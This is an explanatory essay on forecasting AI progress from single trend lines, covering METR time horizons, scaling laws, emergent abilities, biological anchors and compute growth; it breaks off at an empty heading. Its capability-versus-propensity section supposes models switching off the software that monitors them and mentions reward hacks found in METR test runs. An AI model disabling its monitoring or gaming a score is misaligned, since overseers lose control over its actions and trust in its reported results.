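# Forecasting AI progress and dangerous behaviour from a single trend line

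## What a single-metric forecast claims

A single-metric forecast of artificial intelligence plots one quantity against time, fits a curve to the points and extends the curve to a date or an event. The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It plots each model's time horizon against its release date. The models are usually frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable when released. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time since 2019 at seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.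 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newer figures as a doubling every 3.6 months and tasks of about a working week.

People draw large conclusions from that slope. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes a stream of posts to the effect that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge workforce. Some forecasts go further. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was running at about twice its earlier rate, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argued the next day in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence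 within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz starts from the same assessment and concludes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors, is perhaps less than a year away and would probably lead to everyone's death. He also allows that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear or that the laboratories could stop. METR's own claim in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) was much milder. It said that capabilities were rising very rapidly "in some sense", with an unclear link to real-world impact.

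Such forecasts usually track training compute, task length or a capability index. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It measures an input, and forecasters connect it to ability through scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. Task length, which METR uses, measures what a finished model can do in units of human working time. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Cotra's extrapolation uses one such index, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

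### Logarithmic axes

Trend charts of AI usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. If a quantity starts at y₀ and doubles every d years, its value after t years is y₀ × 2^(t/d). Its base-2 logarithm is log₂ y₀ + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months, on two charts that both end at year five.

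| Year | Value | Height on an ordinary axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 3 | 64 | 6% | 60% |
| 4 | 256 | 25% | 80% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

An exponential curve has no moment at which it "takes off". On a linear axis it appears to have one, but the position of that moment depends only on where the chart ends. On a chart that ends at year five, the curve looks almost flat for three years and then rises steeply. Extending the chart to year ten raises its top to about a million, so the year-five value sits at a tenth of one per cent of the height and the steep rise moves to year nine.

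The logarithmic axis also misleads by making large differences in growth look slight. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* compares METR's seven-month doubling with a more recent estimate of three and a half months. On the chart, the second line is only twice as steep, but over five years the slower trend multiplies the horizon by about 380 and the faster one by about 145,000. A large error in the level, however, shifts the forecast date relatively little. If every value in the table were ten times too high, the quantity would reach any given level only about 20 months later than forecast, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings.

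Equal steps on the axis may not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and have the same height on the axis. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no known measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount of "better", in the way that one degree Celsius always represents the same amount of "hotter". If he is right, an exponential trend describes the growth of the measured quantity, and the underlying ability could be growing faster or slower.

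### Five claims between the chart and the conclusion

Five separate claims lie between a chart like METR's and a conclusion like Mowshowitz's:

1. The metric stands for an ability that matters.
2. A simple curve fits the metric's past values.
3. The curve continues beyond the last data point.
4. A certain level on the axis means something in the world, such as "can do a researcher's job".
5. Reaching that level brings a particular danger.

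Each can hold while the next fails.

How well a metric stands for an ability depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a model that scores 95 per cent on a reasoning test but may have learned to solve that test's format and little else. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) A metric may also cover too narrow a range of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster recent progress on three metrics, but these lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train directly for success. Epoch AI cautions that progress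 elsewhere may not have sped up in the same way.

A valid metric may still have no stable trend, but for models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fit its data well, and much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The slope depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026. Estimates of individual models' horizons are less certain than the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but one plausible kind of systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable for forecasting the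 pace of progress than for forecasting that a model will reach a particular horizon.

A good fit to past data does not show that the curve will continue, because curves that match so far can later diverge widely. A logistic curve, which rises and then levels off at a ceiling L, has the formula L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))). Long before its midpoint t₀, this is almost exactly the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). METR declines to fit a logistic partly because the data show no sign of slowing, so tiny differences between points would produce wildly different ceilings. That reasoning is sound, but it also means that the data cannot rule out a ceiling. The trend has continued so far. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that the long-run trend pointed to week-long projects by the late 2020s, or as early as late 2026 if the recent acceleration persisted. By November 2026, METR's measurements had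 reached about a working week.

The same November update shows why a claim about what a level on the axis means needs its own argument. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a normal part of its researchers' work, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. METR had already given three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do any job with an eight-hour day. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an experienced employee. The tasks are nearly all software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They can also be scored by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. How much this matters in practice is in dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are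 Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal work, at an 80 per cent success rate. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Even if a reader correctly understands the level of capability a forecast describes, it is still unclear which event the forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

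Inferring danger from a trend in general capability can overstate or understate the risk. A system might do most economically valuable work and still lack the independent pursuit of goals that worries many safety researchers. Another might be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology while falling well short of general intelligence, which is why several developers tie their safety rules to specific abilities. In that case, a forecaster who relies on the general trend could recognize the danger too late.

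The argument from the chart depends on all five claims, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each claim a 90 per cent chance, provided the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a 59 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each, the figure is 33 per cent. If any claim fails, the chart no longer supports the conclusion, though other evidence may.

### Capability and propensity

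Forecasts of danger often fail to distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities. A capability is something the model can do if it tries, or if someone makes a serious effort to get it to. A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm if used, such as writing working cyberattacks. A propensity is how likely the model is, in given circumstances, to do something it can do.

Suppose two models are equally able to switch off the software that monitors them, so they appear at the same height on a chart of capability. When switching it off would help with a task, the first model does so once in a hundred times and the second once in a million. Over a million such tasks, we would expect 10,000 incidents from the first model and one from the second.

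Which property matters depends on how the harm would happen. The risk that a criminal will use a model to break into a hospital's network depends mostly on the model's capability, whether it refuses, and whether anyone can get around the refusal. A model might also break in unasked while doing some other job. It would need the capability to do so, but the risk would depend on its propensity and how often the opportunity arises.

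A time horizon measures only ability, as METR's procedure shows. Before a test, METR's staff choose the tools and software around the model that best bring out its abilities. Afterwards they look for reward hacks, runs in which the model got its score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct the results where needed. This is the right way to measure ability, but it keeps some of the most direct evidence about behaviour out of the charted number.

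### Other ways to forecast

Sarma and colleagues compare trend extrapolation with other ways of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

In a 2023 survey of expert researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The answers depend heavily on wording. When researchers in the same 2023 survey were asked about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine many people's guesses, and their forecasts change faster in response to news. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. However, questions on these platforms need criteria that someone can check, and those criteria tend to describe something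 easier than what most people mean by AGI.

Models of the inputs to progress are meant to explain the forecast date. Cotra built the most influential one in 2020. It estimates when developers will afford as much computation as some biological reference point, typically the human brain, and its median was around 2050. Its great merit is that all its assumptions are in the open, but modest changes to the biological estimates move the result by decades. Such models also rely on extrapolation, since they have to project spending and hardware prices.

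Compared with these methods, trend extrapolation has the advantage of using observed data, and several independent trends can be checked against one another. But it assumes continuity, so it cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau, and the link between what it measures and general intelligence is unclear. Developers may also train towards a well-known metric until it no longer tracks the ability behind it. Forecasts from all these methods have shifted towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues treat as a sign that the direction is right. They also point out that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so the methods can go wrong together, and their agreement deserves less weight than if they were independent.

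Unlike a single-metric forecast, a scenario describes a possible course of events in enough detail for a government or company to plan its response. It can also include a sudden break that no fitted curve would produce. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials use forecasts mainly as they would use scenarios, to prepare for a range of futures.

They also rate the common signals for robustness, meaning how consistent and independent the signals are rather than how well they predict a date. Trends in compute get a high rating, the continuation of scaling laws a medium one, and specific dates for AGI a low one. The rating for compute applies to a trend in resources, which they describe as necessary but not sufficient for capability.

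## Training compute as the metric

Training compute has one of the most regular histories of the quantities that forecasters plot. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six times. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months. The largest training run of known size produced the model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Outsiders can also see much of the coming supply of compute in advance, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

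This regularity appeals to forecasters, and some legislators have set legal thresholds in FLOP. But a forecast based on compute has to link compute to a model's prediction error, and then prediction error to the tasks the model can do. Researchers understand the first link much better than the second.

### From compute to prediction error

Developers begin by training a language model to predict text. They divide the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

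Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

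A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens needs about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making both the model and the training text ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute, and the predicted loss falls to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. That halves the part of the loss above the floor E. A further hundredfold increase would halve it again, but the improvement would be only half as large. With the first hundredfold increase, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14 to 16 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the ideal predictor.

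Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, was four times too large for the compute used to train it. They tested this by using the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart published by Hoffmann's team and fitted the team's formula to them again. The original constants matched the points poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The team had also rounded the constants before publishing them, which made the match worse. The original confidence intervals were far too narrow, since intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

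| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss at ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The original and re-estimated constants predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, which is close to the data, but different losses for the larger model. The original constants put the larger model's loss slightly below the re-estimated floor, so under the re-estimated constants no amount of compute could reach it. This contradiction is not certain, because the floor has a standard error of 0.03. The advice on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data is more robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in a range of ways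 and confirmed that advice.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show how much such uncertainty can affect a forecast. For four published sets of training runs, they searched for every choice of the five constants that fits at least as well as the one found by the standard procedure. They then extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The curves differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the data set. If compute grows fivefold a year, the forecast dates differ by 1.6 to 3.1 years. Some of this spread exists because the standard procedure does not find the best fit, but a better procedure would not remove all of it. In a synthetic example, two curves that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

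### Emergent abilities and the "mirage" reply

Even an exact forecast of loss does not show which tasks a model will be able to do. For example, a loss of 1.81 does not show whether a model can add three-digit numbers or find a flaw in a program.

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers argued over whether extrapolation could close this gap. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities from the smaller models' scores. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 10²³. On a test of judging how a word is used in context, GPT-3 did no better than chance at 3 × 10²³ FLOP,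 and its developers suggested that its design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute, so a forecast that extended GPT-3's flat scores would have been wrong.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all five are right. The score is then about p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent, which looks like a sudden jump.

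"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether abilities seem to emerge suddenly because of how they are measured. When wrong digits were counted instead of wholly correct answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. Under the strict scoring, but with many more test questions, even the smallest models scored slightly above chance. The paper also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

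Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six of their tasks the loss improved while the scores stayed near chance, but they pointed out that this did not let anyone predict the scale at which the scores would start to rise. Later work also found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, re-scored two knowledge tests with continuous measures, and performance still began to rise only once the loss fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in their random starting point. Their results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure, so training the same model twice could give quite different abilities.

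The scoring explanation therefore accounts for many of the early examples, but not all. It is also of limited help to forecasters, because real tasks are often all-or-nothing, like the strict tests. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run at all. To predict when a model will complete such a task, a forecaster has to find the underlying quantity that improves smoothly, measure it in models that still fail, and know how many steps must all go right.

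### Predicting benchmark scores from loss

Researchers have since tried to predict scores directly, with mixed results. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied where predictability is lost. They measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute, across five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one benchmark of science questions, for example, about 90 per cent of the questions showed a strong correlation with compute (above 0.75) when they looked only at the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. The share fell to 40 per cent when they compared the correct answer with the wrong answers on offer, and fell further when they scored each question as right or wrong.

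Scores are hard to predict because a larger model may give more probability to wrong answers as well as to the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2 per cent and each wrong answer 1 per cent, while a larger model gives the right answer 4 per cent but one wrong answer 5 per cent. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer twice the probability that the small model did. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers, which the scaling law for loss does not cover.

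*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, varied too much to extrapolate or jumped suddenly. Apparently minor choices could change the trend. On one question-answering task, which training text seemed to give faster improvement depended on the text used to measure the loss. A common-sense test showed an irregular trend in one research group's experiments and a clean one in another's. Lourie and colleagues note that their models come from only two projects and that better methods may overcome these difficulties.

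Some newer forecasts are more accurate. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted benchmark accuracy Q directly to training compute C, without using loss as an intermediate step. Their formula was −log Q = A/C^α. They trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters and kept the largest runs out of the fit. For models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, the average error over twelve benchmarks was two percentage points. The largest error, on school mathematics problems, was under six points. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used separate curves for 17 tasks to forecast a composite score of 0.384 for a model left out of the fit, and the model scored 0.387.

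These forecasts succeeded under conditions that a forecast of the whole field cannot meet. The 6.7-fold extension is only about 14 months of growth at the current rate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates over similar distances, about four times the compute in text training and nearly twice in the training that follows. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI extrapolated much further, predicting GPT-4's average result on a programming benchmark from models with a thousandth of the compute, although individual problems did not always follow the trend.

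In all these cases the developer also controlled the training. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed for their direct fit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the evidence that models of different sizes and designs have the same level of ability at the same loss, provided they are trained on the same text. A developer can keep the text the same from one run to the next, but over five years an industry will change its text, its methods and the tasks it cares about.

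### Biological anchors

Long-range forecasters avoided the problem of individual tasks by estimating how much total compute would be enough for human-level work. Because both algorithms and hardware improve, they measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. A new method that reaches the same result with a third of the operations triples effective compute.

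The leading example is Cotra's 2020 report, which used biological reference points, or anchors. One anchor was based on the human brain, with versions for tasks that require planning over seconds, weeks or years. Another was based on the total computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors and measured how much effective compute a project could afford. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

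In a simplified forecast, effective compute starts at C₀ today and grows by a factor of g each year, so it reaches the target R in log(R/C₀) / log g years.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach. He argued that brains, evolution and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount another needs. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1988 and projected human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky expected the first successful system to rely on methods that nobody had yet, so Cotra's numbers might describe properties it would not have. He also observed that her median date was about thirty years away, as the dates in AI forecasts have traditionally been.

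Cotra's report had anticipated part of this objection. It argued that by the time someone could afford the brute-force route, that route or a cheaper one would probably have succeeded. The calculation would then give a rough upper limit on the date, and new methods would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky answered that there is no upper limit unless the brute-force route works, and he doubted that it would. He suspected that a larger version of GPT-3's design would stall not far beyond GPT-3. As for the thirty years, defenders of the report replied that "a few decades away" had been a sensible forecast for much of that time, and that Moravec had come much closer than the people who dismissed the subject.

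Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that no change of method as large as Yudkowsky expected has occurred and that the scaling laws have mostly held. His suspicion about GPT-3's design is harder to judge, because developers have since added other kinds of training to it. But he was right that the Bio Anchors forecast date was too late.

The retrospective attributes most of the error to the expected growth rate of effective compute. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. John Crox checked this in 2025 against data from Epoch AI and found a factor of 10.7. Extra hardware and longer training runs contributed a factor of 3.6, and better algorithms contributed another factor of 3.0, compared with the 1.3 or so Cotra had expected. She based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly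 on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be somewhat slower. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 system had become an easy task.

The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. The forecast had to cover roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which takes about 22 years from 2020 at 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year. The full models are similarly sensitive to the growth rate. Davidson's gave a median of 2043, which moved to 2030 when Crox reran it with the measured growth rates. The choice of biological anchor drew most of the criticism at the time but made much less difference. Astral Codex Ten reports that the estimates barely change if one keeps only the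 most plausible anchor, a human brain planning over hours or days.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. A critic writing as Nostalgebraist warned that such an elaborate calculation might depend on one or two inputs, and named algorithmic progress as one to distrust. Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of more recent compute-based models in the 2030s.

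### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his forecast in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) on past models rather than biology. He estimated that hardware and algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year. He likened GPT-2 (2019) to a preschool child and GPT-4 (2023) to a bright high-school student, and argued that another jump of similar size by 2027 could plausibly produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher. He expected extra gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and letting them reason at length.

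Together his two rates come to one order of magnitude a year, close to the 10.7-fold growth that Crox later calculated. The step from effective compute to ability is much weaker. It rests on a comparison between models and schoolchildren that nobody has measured, and on the assumption that the next five orders of magnitude will raise ability as much as the last five did. The scaling law does not support that assumption, since each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Ability might still rise by equal or larger steps, but a forecaster would need evidence about ability to know.

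### Reinforcement learning and computation at answering time

Since 2024, two changes in how developers build and run models have weakened the link between training compute and ability. The first is the wide use of reinforcement learning after training on text. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues does not cover it, because the formula relates parameters and training text to error in predicting text. A model can become far better at mathematics this way without becoming better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article.

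Models also now do much more computation while answering. They may write out a long chain of reasoning or make many attempts at one problem. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and its attempts are independent, it has an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in twenty. This helps only if there is a way to recognise the correct attempt. On two programming benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues found that the chance of at least one success rose predictably with the number of attempts, and more steeply for models with more training compute. One trained model can therefore get many different scores, depending on how much computation its user pays for, but a chart of training compute shows it at only one position.

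AI progress appears to have sped up without a matching change in the growth of training compute. OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the leading score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points for models without such reasoning. Yet Epoch AI uses a single rate to describe the growth of training compute since 2020. METR also estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled and, according to Globaia's summary of the assessment, ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

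Compute still predicts some abilities well. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered results for about 7,000 versions of models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 per cent of models exceed after post-training. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and general reasoning, the share of newer models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the expected share. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the boundary, so a forecaster who relied on compute would have increasingly underestimated performance in mathematics.

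Effective compute could in principle include the gains from reinforcement learning by counting it as another improvement in algorithms, but a model would then have a different effective compute for each kind of task. The same new method might be equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute for mathematics and almost no increase for factual recall. Cotra's error arose in a similar way, when she applied a rate of improvement from image recognition to AI in general.

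Growth in training compute may also slow. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth to longer training runs, and calculates that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. On current trends, the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027, although they could compensate by using more chips at once. Their compute has also grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that this could end within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 30 months, compared with about 17 months at the rate training compute has grown since 2020.

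## Task length as the metric

Unlike training compute, a model's time horizon rises when reinforcement learning or longer reasoning lets it complete harder tasks. Hours of human work are also easy to picture. Much of the dispute over METR's chart is about whether human hours measure difficulty for a machine, and how accurately people can estimate the hours a task takes.

### From tasks to a trend

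METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues. It starts from a set of tasks. The January 2026 version has 228: 66 very short software tasks (SWAA), 157 longer and more varied ones (HCAST) and five AI research problems (RE-Bench). Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail. A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complicated system counts as one long task, because each repair exposes faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

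METR then pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. According to Fithian, about four people typically attempt each task. METR sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people took 30 minutes and 2 hours, the geometric mean would be 1 hour, while the ordinary average would be 75 minutes. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's figure instead.

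Each model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. METR fits a curve to each model's passes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task's human time. The fitting program chooses h and β to make the observed results as likely as possible. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic: the logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

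t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Many tasks are variants of one another, so the program weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family. A family of twenty tasks therefore counts about as much as four and a half unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR resamples families, tasks and attempts from its data and repeats the fit on each new sample.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Fithian points out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates. The exponential growth is therefore a pattern in the results and is not built into the method.

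Models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not how long a model can work on its own, though people often read it that way.

### A worked example

In August 2025 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes the results as a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes. So h is 137 minutes. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, which gives the slope:

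(137/25)^β = 4, so β = ln 4 / ln 5.48 = 1.386 / 1.701 = 0.815

GPT-5's predicted success rate is 50 per cent on a task of 2 hours 17 minutes. Doubling a task's length multiplies the model's odds of success by 2^(−0.815), or 0.57, so its predicted success rate on a task of 4 hours 34 minutes is 36 per cent.

GPT-5's horizon is 137 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate. A 99 per cent success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so the horizon on the same curve falls to 137 / 99^(1/0.815), which is 137 / 281, or about half a minute.

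| Predicted success rate | Task length in human time |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12 h 30 min |
| 50% | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 25 min |
| 90% | 9 min |
| 95% | 3 min 40 s |
| 99% | 29 s |

METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, and there is good reason to distrust those in the bottom row. On the logarithmic scale, the 99 per cent point lies 3.3 times as far from the 50 per cent point as the 80 per cent point does, so any error in the slope has a larger effect there. An 80 per cent horizon of 20 minutes for GPT-5 would imply a 99 per cent horizon of 14 seconds, while one of 30 minutes would imply 54 seconds.

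The result also depends on the shape of the curve. If GPT-5's chance of success halved with every additional 2 hours 17 minutes that a task takes a human, its 50 per cent horizon would be the same, but its 99 per cent horizon would be two minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both shapes to results on mathematical puzzles. The two fits ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of a similar size, so data of this kind do little to show which shape is right.

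Better data would be expensive. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026) on the limits of the method, estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, while the whole suite has 228. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2 per cent of them were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions or marking, even a perfect model would score 98 per cent, and every model would have a 99 per cent horizon of zero.

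Failures on easy tasks already distort the time horizons that METR publishes. Models occasionally fail a trivial task, and because the logistic curve gives such a failure almost no probability, fitting it flattens the whole curve. In a 2026 study for METR, Alexander Barry took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The altered results were strictly better, yet the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

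At its 50 per cent horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian found the same tendency across the whole data set, where 83 per cent of model-and-task pairs had all passes or all failures, compared with about 60 per cent expected if repeated attempts were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the success rate suggests.

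### How the estimates have changed

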